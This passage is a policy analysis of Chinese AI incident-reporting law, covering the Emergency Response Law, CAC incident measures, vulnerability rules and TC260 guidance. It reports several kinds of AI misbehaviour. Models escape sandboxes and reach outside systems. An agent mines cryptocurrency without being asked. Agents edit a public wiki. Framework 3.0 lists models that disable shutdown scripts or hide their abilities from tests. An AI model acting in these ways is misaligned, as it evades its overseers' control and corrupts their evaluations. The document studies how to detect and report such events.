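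The law does not define "serious social harm", but the threshold is lower than the phrase suggests, because even an industrial accident with one or two deaths has a grade. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) uses "catastrophe" for events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. An AI incident could be far smaller than that and still be an emergency.

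How likely the harm has to be is less clear. Article 60 covers conditions that *may* lead to an event, and Article 2 covers events that *may* cause serious harm. If each "may" meant a one-in-ten chance, the duty would apply to a 1% risk of serious harm. A literal reading might cover almost any capable model, so a court would presumably require more than a bare possibility.

The emergency measures in Article 73 let the authorities restrict the use of equipment after an accident and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. The authorities could plausibly use these powers against a model already on the market. But if a developer can remove the danger by not releasing the model, it is harder to argue that emergency measures are necessary.

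The category for AI is unsettled. The February 2025 National Emergency Response Plan counts cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents but does not place AI in any of the four categories.

### The AI entry in the national plan

The published text of the plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed, mentions AI once, in a long sentence about monitoring. These are the parts that matter:

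| Chinese | Translation | Function in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 各地各有关部门 | All localities and relevant departments | Who must act |
| 综合监测 | Comprehensive monitoring | What they must strengthen |
| 人工智能安全等 | AI safety (or security), and so on | The last item on the list of things to monitor |
| 群测群防 | Monitoring and prevention by the public | Something to combine with professional monitoring |
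| 苗头性信息 | Early indications | What they should find, if it may lead to an emergency |

The sentence gives officials a task but does not require developers to report. The plan's rule on reporting events that may become serious does not cover an early sign of danger, because it applies only once there is an event.

The plan lists AI security as something to monitor, and some readers have overstated what this entry means. Zhang and colleagues describe AI security as one of the areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention", but that phrase belongs to a separate clause about how to monitor. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) describes the plan as listing AI security as "a potential national disaster", but the same list includes traffic conditions and the movement of people, which are not disasters.

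The entry still makes it harder for an official who receives a warning about a model to dismiss AI as someone else's responsibility, or for a developer to claim that AI has nothing to do with emergencies.

### A test that reveals a dangerous capability

Suppose a developer's tests show that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or can break into the software that runs a power grid.

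There is a good argument that the developer must report this, since nobody is better placed to understand the result and Chinese officials already treat such capabilities as dangerous in themselves. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, in September 2026 as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The same month, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that evaluates AI risks, reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology. A Chinese developer with a similar model would struggle to argue that serious harm was unforeseeable.

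The best argument against reporting is that a capability is not an abnormal condition. A chemical plant may store tonnes of dangerous chlorine, but it calls the county only when something goes wrong, such as a rise in pressure. A dangerous capability is like the stored chlorine. It does no harm unless the model leaves the developer's control and somebody misuses it, and the developer can add safeguards before release. A capability also becomes harder to call abnormal as more models reach the same scores.

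Article 35, which deals with sources of danger, looks like a better fit, but it covers emergencies that may occur within the organisation (本单位), whereas a user's attack would happen somewhere else. It also requires reports only "as prescribed", and the emergency guidelines from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, are only guidance.

The argument against reporting is probably stronger while the model stays contained. That changes if the managers decide to release it without adequate safeguards, as in the engineer's case, because that decision is the equivalent of the rising pressure.

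### A model that gets out of its sandbox

Developers usually train and test models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems, but sandboxes sometimes fail. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers soon found similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The incidents covered in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) include a sandbox breach involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

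When a model gets past a control, the event fits the law better than a test score does, because it is sudden and unplanned and the model may do it again. If the model has broken into another organisation's computers, there has arguably been a cybersecurity incident, which the national plan counts as an accident. The developer would then have to report it whether or not it counted as "abnormal".

But suppose the model only reached another machine on the developer's own network, and staff shut it down within minutes. The developer could argue that society was never in danger and that Article 35 tells organisations to fix their own hazards. It could add that models exploit bugs in their test software fairly often, sometimes because that is the easiest way to finish the task. If every developer reported every such case, officials would soon stop reading the reports.

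The law could reasonably be read to require a report once a model reaches a system that its developer does not control. That reading would exclude earlier escapes inside the company, even though reporting those would give officials more time to act.

Another weakness is that Article 60 applies only to people who find an abnormal condition. A company that never checks its logs therefore has nothing to report, and it faces no separate penalty for failing to check.

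### A near miss with a deployed agent

In early 2026, Chinese technology companies and local governments quickly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's national computer emergency response centre then warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or core production data, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

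Suppose that a hospital uses an agent like this to tidy its files, the agent starts to delete patient records, and a technician stops it just in time. One could say that the danger has passed, while Article 60 concerns what may happen next. The harm would also have fallen on one hospital, which may have had backups, so it is not obviously "social". And there are so many agents that county offices could not read a report about every mistake that someone caught. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained environments.

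The technician stopped one copy of the agent, but the fault remains in all the others, and another hospital may have nobody watching. Article 60 covers conditions that may lead to an emergency, and a fault that could recur in a widely used product is such a condition. Chinese work safety rules already require reports of some dangerous incidents that hurt nobody.

The reply seems right for repeatable faults that could disrupt something the public depends on. But the duty falls first on the technician and the hospital, who may see only a software glitch. The developer could notice the same fault at ten hospitals, but it has no duty to report these cases unless it finds out about them.

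### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights is easier to classify than the other signs. The Strategist points out that AI dangers often fit badly into categories made for cyber incidents, because a model that shows someone how to make a weapon has not breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system. Stealing weights does breach confidentiality. It is also sudden, and the developer cannot undo it.

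Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give three conditions that together justify raising the alarm before any harm occurs:

- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

The theft of a dangerous model could meet all three. The thief may be able to remove the model's safeguards within days. The developer knows what the model can do but cannot see what the thief does with it.

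A Chinese developer has an unusually good argument that the theft of its model's weights is not an emergency. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and defend the practice partly by saying that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work. If publishing a model's weights is not an emergency, it is hard to see why the theft of similar weights should be one, since the developer loses money but society is not harmed.

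That answer works for a stolen model roughly as capable as those already public, but not for one the developer held back because its test results were alarming. Whether the theft must be reported therefore depends largely on what the model can do, and a developer that never ran the tests cannot know which case applies.

### Thresholds written in advance

In each case, the person who finds the sign has to decide whether it is serious enough to report. Zhang and colleagues want developers to make more of these decisions in advance, through frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names levels of dangerous capability, commits to testing for them, and sets out the safeguards it will add if a model reaches one. Some developers also promise in their policies to tell the authorities. Google DeepMind, for example, promises to share information with appropriate government authorities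 when a model reaches a critical capability level.

The Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases: preventing emergencies, monitoring for them, responding to them and rebuilding afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' proposed scheme, writing the thresholds and planning the safeguards are part of prevention, and regular testing is part of monitoring. They compare the tests to the seismic monitoring that gives early warning of earthquakes.

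Zhang and colleagues propose using China's existing registration system. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must already register many of their models and pass a safety assessment before release. Under a 2025 national standard, they keep certain documents and test the model for 31 risks, most of which concern problems such as illegal content and discrimination. The proposal would add a frontier safety policy to the documents and include tests for catastrophic risks in the assessment. At a minimum, the policy would list several thresholds above the model's present abilities and the extra safeguards for each.

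The proposal links these policies to the law's phases rather than to Article 60, but thresholds could help with that article too. Suppose a developer writes in January that a model crosses its biological threshold if novices using it can complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. In June, novices using the model complete 55% of the steps. The developer would struggle to argue in court that the result was unremarkable, because it had already described such a result as a reason for alarm. An employee who reported the result could also justify doing so more easily.

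Developers that set their own reporting thresholds have a reason to set them high. One that would have to call the authorities when a model reaches 50% could write 80% instead. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judges Meta's trigger for adding safeguards to be too high. xAI had numerical thresholds, but its framework covered few risks and did not specify how crossing a threshold would lead to safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most developers' policies do not rely heavily on numbers. Zhang and colleagues allow for regulators to set the thresholds, but results could then cluster just below a fixed number, as happened with the death ceilings.

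Companies can also abandon their policies. Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development in February 2026, and by July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a wider retreat. Chinese companies have fewer policies to abandon. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey behind the index that Axios covered. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that the policies should be compulsory because voluntary promises are weak.

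But making them compulsory through registration would leave a more serious gap. Registration takes place shortly before a public release, which is too late for a model that escapes its sandbox in training, and a model that the company uses only internally may never be registered. A single assessment also goes out of date. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives the rapid pace of AI as the reason for re-evaluating risks frequently.

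Finally, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, thresholds work only for dangers that somebody anticipated. Thresholds would settle many arguments about capability tests and some about stolen weights. They would help less with the sandbox escape and the hospital's agent, where the concern is what the model did.

### How often models cross a line

The law is vague about dangerous test results, which may matter because Concordia AI's monitoring suggests that such results are fairly common. Its platform tests leading models for risks in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and gives each model a risk index. An early set of results, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reported record highs in all four areas. Over a year, the highest index recorded rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

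In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain part of the rise.

A duty to report each crossing would therefore have produced several reports in one summer. A national office could handle that many, but if nearly every new model crosses a line, officials learn little from each report and need another line further up. The risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in 2025 has two lines. The "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for more protection and oversight, and the "red line" marks unacceptable risk. Regulators could require a report at the yellow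 line, while there is still time to do something about the model.

An outside body like Concordia mostly tests models it can access, usually after release. Its evaluations show that worrying capabilities are common in such models, but they cannot show how many similar results developers saw first and kept to themselves.

### What written criteria miss

Clearer criteria do not guarantee that anyone will catch the right incidents. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents, some with variations. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have raised an alarm, when, and on what evidence.

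| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI help; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; poisoning of model data |
| Alert: share information or offer support | Exposed database on a platform for AI agents; strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent |
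| Discard: no international response | Alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; failure to escalate a credible warning |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI played an obvious part, but less well for early signs of danger. They excluded the ricin case, which was a near miss with a potential weapon of mass destruction. They also excluded a case in which someone failed to pass on a credible warning, which is the problem a reporting law should solve. These results do not prove that a Chinese authority would have missed the same cases, because an incident that needs no international response may still warrant a report to a national regulator.

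Gomez and colleagues attribute such failures to missing prerequisites: a reporting threshold works only if someone holds the relevant data and the rules define what counts as an incident. Article 60 requires immediate reporting, but it leaves the definition to the person reporting and does not ensure that anyone collects the data.

The Emergency Response Law avoids one common design fault. The AI laws of California and the European Union mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, whereas the duty in Article 60 can apply before any harm occurs. On this point, the Chinese law is better designed for early warning than laws written specifically for AI.

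It does less well on the others. One fault is the use of legal terms that nobody can test in practice, such as "serious social harm" and "abnormal conditions". The European Union's rules on technology failures in finance instead use figures that a bank can count, such as 100,000 affected clients.

Judging each incident separately is also a mistake. Ten hospitals might each have a small scare with the same agent, and each might sensibly decide that it was too minor to report. Article 62 requires governments to combine information about hazards, which could reveal the pattern, but only if the hospitals report their incidents.

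The word "sudden" is also a problem, because some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a chatbot slowly made such problems worse, there would be no particular day on which to report an emergency. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of such harms and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally. This approach would fit Article 60 fairly well, because a sudden rise in the rate is easier to describe as an abnormal condition than the harm itself.

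For the most dangerous signs, they borrow an idea from public health. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Their criteria similarly call for immediate escalation, before anyone proves harm, if a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals model weights, or a developer loses control of a model. Chinese regulators could probably adopt a similar list without amending the Emergency Response Law, because Article 35 already requires organisations to report "as prescribed".

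A list like this would cover the worst versions of all four signs, but someone would still have to decide whether a given case belongs on it. The ricin plot was among the discarded incidents even though help with biological and chemical weapons is one of the three automatic triggers.

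## What must Chinese AI developers already report under other rules?

Chinese AI developers already have to report serious cyber incidents, illegal uses of their services and flaws in their software. The rules that require this fill some of the gaps in the Emergency Response Law by naming a regulator, setting deadlines and fining companies that don't comply. But most of them apply only after something has gone wrong, or once a product is on the market. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model could probably keep quiet without breaking any of them. Official guidance from September 2026 describes that kind of danger in some detail but does not bind companies.

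### Four hours to reach the province

The most detailed deadlines come from the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法), in force since 1 November 2025. They bind anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including every developer with an online model. The Cybersecurity Law already required network operators to report harmful incidents, and Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that the measures create no new substantive obligations. They mainly add deadlines in hours, which the CAC's question-and-answer sheet on the measures gives for three groups.

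| Who has the incident | First report | Onward report to the CAC, for the top two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | The department that protects that sector, and the police: 1 hour | Half an hour |
| Central government bodies and their institutes | Their own cyberspace office: 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Everyone else, including most AI developers | The provincial cyberspace office: 4 hours | 1 hour |

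The CAC should therefore hear of a serious incident at a private developer within five hours. Unlike a company's report under the Emergency Response Law, this report does not go through the county and city levels. If the cause is unclear, the company can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

Individuals can report too. The CAC has opened a hotline (12387), a website and email address belonging to the national computer emergency response centre, and three other channels. An engineer could use these to reach a national body without going through their employer or the province. But the measures' 14 articles, as translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, do not promise confidentiality, a reward or protection from dismissal.

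The penalties are better designed to encourage reporting than those in the Emergency Response Law. If a company reports an incident late, omits it, falsifies it or conceals it, and major harm results, the authorities must punish the company more heavily. If the company took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time, they may reduce or waive the penalty. The Cybersecurity Law sets the fines. Its amended version, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for violations with especially serious consequences, ten times the maximum in Article 96 of the Emergency Response Law.

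However, the leniency is discretionary, so a company cannot count on it. The heavier penalty for concealment depends on harm, like the sanctions for officials under Article 95.

Harm is part of the definition of an incident as well. The measures cover events that damage networks, information systems or data and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The company must then grade the event, and it has to report only those that are "relatively serious" or worse. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, lists some of the thresholds for the top grade:

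- a leak of personal information about 100 million people;
- disruption of transport or utilities for more than 10 million people;
- direct losses of more than 100 million yuan.

These figures are much easier to apply than "serious social harm", but they all measure damage, which the company is the first to estimate.

A test showing that a model could help make a pathogen damages no network, so the measures do not cover it. If a model gets out of its sandbox and staff stop it on the company's own machines, the damage will probably be too small to report. If the model breaks into another company's systems, that company has clearly had an incident but may not know it, and the measures do not clearly require the model's developer to report it.

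Stolen weights fit better, because the thief has taken data. But the incident is hard to grade, because the developer still has its own copy and can argue that it has lost very little, and the weights may not reveal anyone's personal information. The industry ministry's trial plan for data security incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, may be a better match. It covers leaked or illegally obtained data if this harms national security, the public interest or the rights of a person or organisation. A developer could hardly deny that the theft of its model had harmed its own rights.

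In that plan, officials have already applied the Emergency Response Law to a digital hazard. The plan lists the law first among its legal bases and uses the same four grades. The CAC's measures draw on the law less explicitly. They penalize the same four reporting faults as Article 61 but cite only cybersecurity and data laws as their basis.

### What users do with a chatbot

In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI services, China's first rules written specifically for such services. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the relevant authority. The article also requires a provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service to restrict or cut off that user, keep records, and report the violation to the authority.

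Neither duty has a deadline in hours. Where other laws set penalties, those penalties apply. Otherwise the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism, order the provider to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

These duties could produce useful warnings about misuse. For example, a chatbot provider might notice that one customer has asked for help with the same nerve agent on thirty evenings. If the customer is breaking the law, the provider must report it, even though nobody has made the nerve agent. The Emergency Response Law would probably cover this as an abnormal condition, but Article 14 covers it much more clearly.

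The same questions from the developer's own testers would lead to no report. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The exclusion is deliberate. According to *AI Safety in China*, a group of Chinese legal scholars and company researchers argue in *Science* that the rules help innovation by concentrating on service providers and exempting research and open-source models. The group includes the lead drafters of two model AI laws and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

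The exemption makes sense for most research. A laboratory may train hundreds of experimental models in a year, and officials would learn little from reports on all of them. But the exemption applies equally to a student's small language model and to the most capable system in the country. The article seems to acknowledge this problem, since it recommends "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and mentions extreme risks from the misuse of open-source ones.

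Registration before a public release gives the authorities some information, mostly about content. They can also inspect a provider and ask about its training data and algorithms, but an inspector who does not know that a biological test produced alarming results may not ask for them.

### When a flaw is enough

China's rules on software vulnerabilities come closest to a duty to report a danger before it causes harm. The industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September. A company that provides a network product, either hardware or software, must report a vulnerability in it to the industry ministry's online platform within two days of learning about the flaw. The report describes the product, its version, the flaw and the harm it could do. The platform passes the report on to the police ministry's information centre and the national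 computer emergency response centre.

The company must report the flaw even if nobody has exploited it, and it does not have to predict an emergency. The report goes straight to a national ministry. All three features would be valuable in a rule for AI.

The rule fits dangerous capabilities poorly because they are usually not flaws in the software. A model that can write working malware may be doing what its training made it able to do. A trick that gets past a released model's safeguards looks more like a vulnerability, although the rule was written with conventional bugs in mind. An unreleased model is even harder to fit under the rule, because its developer is not yet providing it to anyone.

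Suppose a developer tests a new model on common office software, and the model finds 300 unknown vulnerabilities in a weekend. Each software maker must report the flaws in its own products once it learns of them. The rules encourage the developer to pass on what it found, but its main duty concerns its own products. The ministry could therefore receive 300 reports from dozens of companies without learning that a single model found every flaw, which would matter more than most of the flaws themselves.

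The best-known enforcement case began in November 2021, when engineers at Alibaba Cloud discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the foundation that maintains it. The ministry learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform. The two-day rule may not have applied, because Alibaba Cloud had found the flaw but had not written Log4j. The suspension was fairly mild, but it showed that the ministry expected a large company to report important discoveries whether or not the rule strictly required it.

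The Cybersecurity Law has a broader version of this duty. Anyone who provides a network product *or service* and finds a security defect, a vulnerability or a similar risk must fix it immediately, tell users and report it to the authorities as prescribed. A hospital's AI agent that deletes patient records may have a security defect, so the law might require its developer to report a near miss. But the law does not define "security defect" for AI, and the duty begins only when someone provides the product or service.

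The 2025 amendment did not close this gap. It added Article 20, under which the state supports AI research, improves ethical rules and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI's newsletter notes that the article creates no binding obligations for developers. The article could still help a regulator that wants to create such obligations, because the law now lists monitoring AI risks among the state's tasks.

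All the rules in the table are binding.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for silence | Reaches danger before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC incident measures (2025) | Damage to networks, systems or data, "relatively serious" or worse | 4 hours for most developers | Provincial cyberspace office | Cybersecurity Law fines, heavier if concealment causes major harm | Only if there is damage, as with stolen weights |
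| Generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content or illegal use | None in hours | Relevant authority | Under other laws, or from a warning to suspension of the service | No |
| Vulnerability rules (2021) | A flaw in a network product | 2 days | Industry ministry | Cybersecurity Law fines | Rarely |
| Cybersecurity Law, product and service defects | A security defect or similar risk | Promptly, as prescribed | Relevant authority | Cybersecurity Law fines | Rarely |

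### An emergency plan for chatbots

TC260 published the first Chinese guidance on AI emergencies on 22 September 2025. The guidelines are for companies that provide generative AI services. TC260 had released a draft in December 2024 and closed the consultation less than two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Each incident gets one of four grades, based on how important the affected service and data are, how much business the company loses and how much harm society suffers. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would get the top grade, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would get the second.

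The work falls into four phases, much like those of the Emergency Response Law.

| Phase in the guidelines | What the provider should do | Nearest phase in the Emergency Response Law |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up a response team and rules for escalating problems, train staff, run drills | Prevention |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch the model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic, with automatic alerts | Monitoring |
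| Response | Grade the incident, start the plan, suspend or retrain the model, report to regulators | Response |
| Review | Investigate, share lessons, update plans and training | Rebuilding |

Providers must report to regulators only in the third phase, when they already have an incident to grade, and only if the incident is significant. The automatic alerts come earlier, but they go to the company's own staff. A provider could therefore follow the guidelines and never tell regulators about a week of strange behaviour that ended without an incident.

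The guidelines also barely cover the most dangerous capabilities. They count it as a content incident if a model shares techniques for hacking or stealing data, but they don't mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control of a model, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. This fits with other official bodies' priorities at the time. Two months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority, judging the possible harm very high but unlikely to happen soon, according to a later issue of the newsletter.

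TC260 cannot punish a provider that ignores the guidelines. They belong to a series of "practice guides", which another guide in the series describes as technical documents meant to publicise standards and help people apply them. They may still be useful, because a company that has a response team and has practised calling the regulator can report faster in a real incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) calls China's AI emergency preparedness mechanisms underdeveloped, even though Chinese rules already require some assessments and incident reports. The guidelines improve preparation for ordinary incidents first.

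### Framework 3.0 describes the danger

TC260 took frontier risks much more seriously a year later. On 14 September 2026 it released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, written under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and may develop faster than people can predict and control it.

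The framework lists several dangers that a developer would probably see before anyone else did:

- a model that refuses to shut down, and alters or disables the shutdown script;
- a model that recognises a test and hides what it can do;
- a model that breaks out of isolation to improve its test score and gets into real outside systems;
- faults in computing infrastructure that let someone steal a model's weights.

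It treats the first three as having already happened to some models, citing industry reports. It also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could launch a cyberattack on its own, which in a severe case might cause widespread incidents without warning.

In its framework, a national standards body working with the CAC has described a model escaping its sandbox as a safety risk, under the heading "unexpected autonomous behaviour". This could strengthen the case that such behaviour is an "abnormal condition" under Article 60 of the Emergency Response Law. A developer might have argued in 2024 that it was just a quirk of testing, but that would be harder to argue now. Still, calling something a risk does not make every instance of it an emergency, and the framework also lists "hallucinations", which chatbots produce every day.

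The framework is not legally binding, but regulators can use it as a standard when they judge a company, as Wen Yuheng (文禹衡) of the China University of Political Science and Law explained to state television in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen added that following it may also win users' trust. Neither would give a company much reason to disclose an embarrassing test result, since nobody outside the company would know the result existed.

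Outside testing could make it riskier for companies to hide bad results, because a regulator might run the same test. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun (李阳春) of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own evaluations with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei (王志伟), an official at a CAC technical centre, told the same programme that China still lacks regular professional testing of some basic things, including whether a model's safety guardrails work. Spot checks would also have to cover unreleased models.

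One of the framework's five principles is to build a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI stays under human control. The national five-year plan for 2026–2030 also calls for AI monitoring and emergency response, and President Xi Jinping asked for something similar in April 2025. These texts set out what officials should build, but they don't include a reporting contact or deadline for developers.

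### Waiting for an AI law

A national AI law could turn some of this guidance into duties, but China has been slow to write one. The State Council announced plans for such a law in 2023. By late 2025 the legislature's plans had become vaguer, and Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter that the law was not an urgent priority.

The government's tone changed in 2026. On 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up the law, according to a weekly digest from a state research centre for industrial cybersecurity. The agency repeated the promise in November but has not given a date. The revision of the Emergency Response Law took more than four years.

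A mandatory standard on basic safety requirements for AI agents may arrive sooner. The same digest reported in July that the national standards authority had approved work on it. Companies would have to comply with it, unlike TC260's guides, so it could in principle require them to report a repeated near miss. But it concerns the *application* of agents, so it is better suited to problems in hospitals and offices than to a discovery inside a developer's laboratory.

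The lawyer Sofia Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which providers of generative AI services are liable for harm only if they are at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as systems become more autonomous.

This could make developers more or less willing to report. A developer that knew about a dangerous test result, released the model and told nobody would look careless in court, so reporting early might help its defence. But a written report also proves that the developer knew about the result, so a cautious company lawyer might prefer that the developer never run the test.

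Two groups of legal scholars have written model AI laws to try to speed up legislation, and Concordia AI covered expert drafts again in October 2026. None of these drafts is binding, but scholars who write them often advise the people who write the laws.

Zhou Hui (周辉) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the groups, has made the proposal most clearly relevant to emergencies. In an essay that Concordia AI's newsletter covered in late 2025, Zhou criticises China's AI rules as fragmented and weakly implemented, with unclear authority. The reporting rules support this criticism. A developer whose model weights were stolen might have to contact the provincial cyberspace office, the police and the industry regulator, but it might not have to report a dangerous test result to anyone.

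Zhou wants a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk AI technology, with strict conditions to prevent officials from abusing it. This power would apply earlier than the emergency measures in the Emergency Response Law, since it could cover a model that is still in development and has harmed nobody.

Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. The safety valve would also do little unless the State Council already knew about the dangerous model.

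## Where could a warning from an AI developer stop on its way to Beijing?

Before the State Council can suspend a dangerous model, someone at the developer has to notice the danger and managers have to decide to report it. Under the Emergency Response Law, the report then normally goes through district, city and provincial governments, and officials at any level could hold it back. The 2024 revision concentrates on those officials, which makes sense after Wuhan. With AI, though, a warning is probably more likely to stop inside the company.

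### Two models that got online

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was meant to have no internet access found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and published a report on the incident within a week.

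In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team linked to Alibaba describes a similar surprise while training an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The team suspected a wrong setting or a break-in, but the violations kept returning at irregular times. The team then compared the firewall's records with its training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to do these things and its tasks didn't require them.

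The paper's account of the incident does not mention a report to any authority, though the team may have made one. The team deserves credit for publishing what happened.

Suppose a mid-sized developer in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province and home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, is training a model. At 3 a.m., the model gets onto the internet and asks an outside chatbot for help. An alert goes off, and an engineer stops the run two hours later. Nobody is hurt, and the model seems to have damaged nothing.

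### The engineer

On Tuesday morning perhaps five people know what happened, and they first have to decide what kind of problem it is, which can be hard. The ROME team initially looked for an ordinary security problem, and it took repeated alerts to lead it to the model.

OpenAI's staff seem to have made the opposite mistake earlier in 2026, when its agents spent about four weeks editing a public wiki. The agents first succeeded in editing it on 24 May, according to SiliconANGLE, and a moderator noticed the traffic in June. On 21 June someone apparently browsed the wiki from OpenAI's own network, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI later explained that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, "largely as a research question".

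A company would naturally respond to a suspected hacker by calling its security staff, or to an interesting result by writing a paper, without thinking to call the district government.

The engineer also has something to lose. If the model escaped through a badly configured sandbox, the engineer may have configured it. Stopping the run wastes expensive computing time, and colleagues may be waiting for the results. The law offers little protection to an engineer who bypasses the managers, so the engineer will probably tell the managers or nobody. Writing the incident up as research can bring some professional credit, but the paper may come out months later.

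Chinese researchers are getting better at recognising such events. They produced a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI database figures cited in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure. A large company with a safety team would probably understand the Hangzhou incident within a day or two. At a smaller company, a tired engineer might record it as a bug, close the gap and restart the run.

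Better monitoring helps, but it doesn't guarantee a quick response. In August 2026 OpenAI announced tools that should alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of any worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If those teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. About a month later, the alert about the research model came in half the allowed time, but the run still continued for hours. A developer without such tools might learn that its model had spent a night online only if it keeps logs and somebody reads them.

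### The managers

If the engineer does tell the managers, they know enough to report but may not want to. A report could bring an inspection, a pause in training and awkward questions from investors, while not reporting carries no clear penalty.

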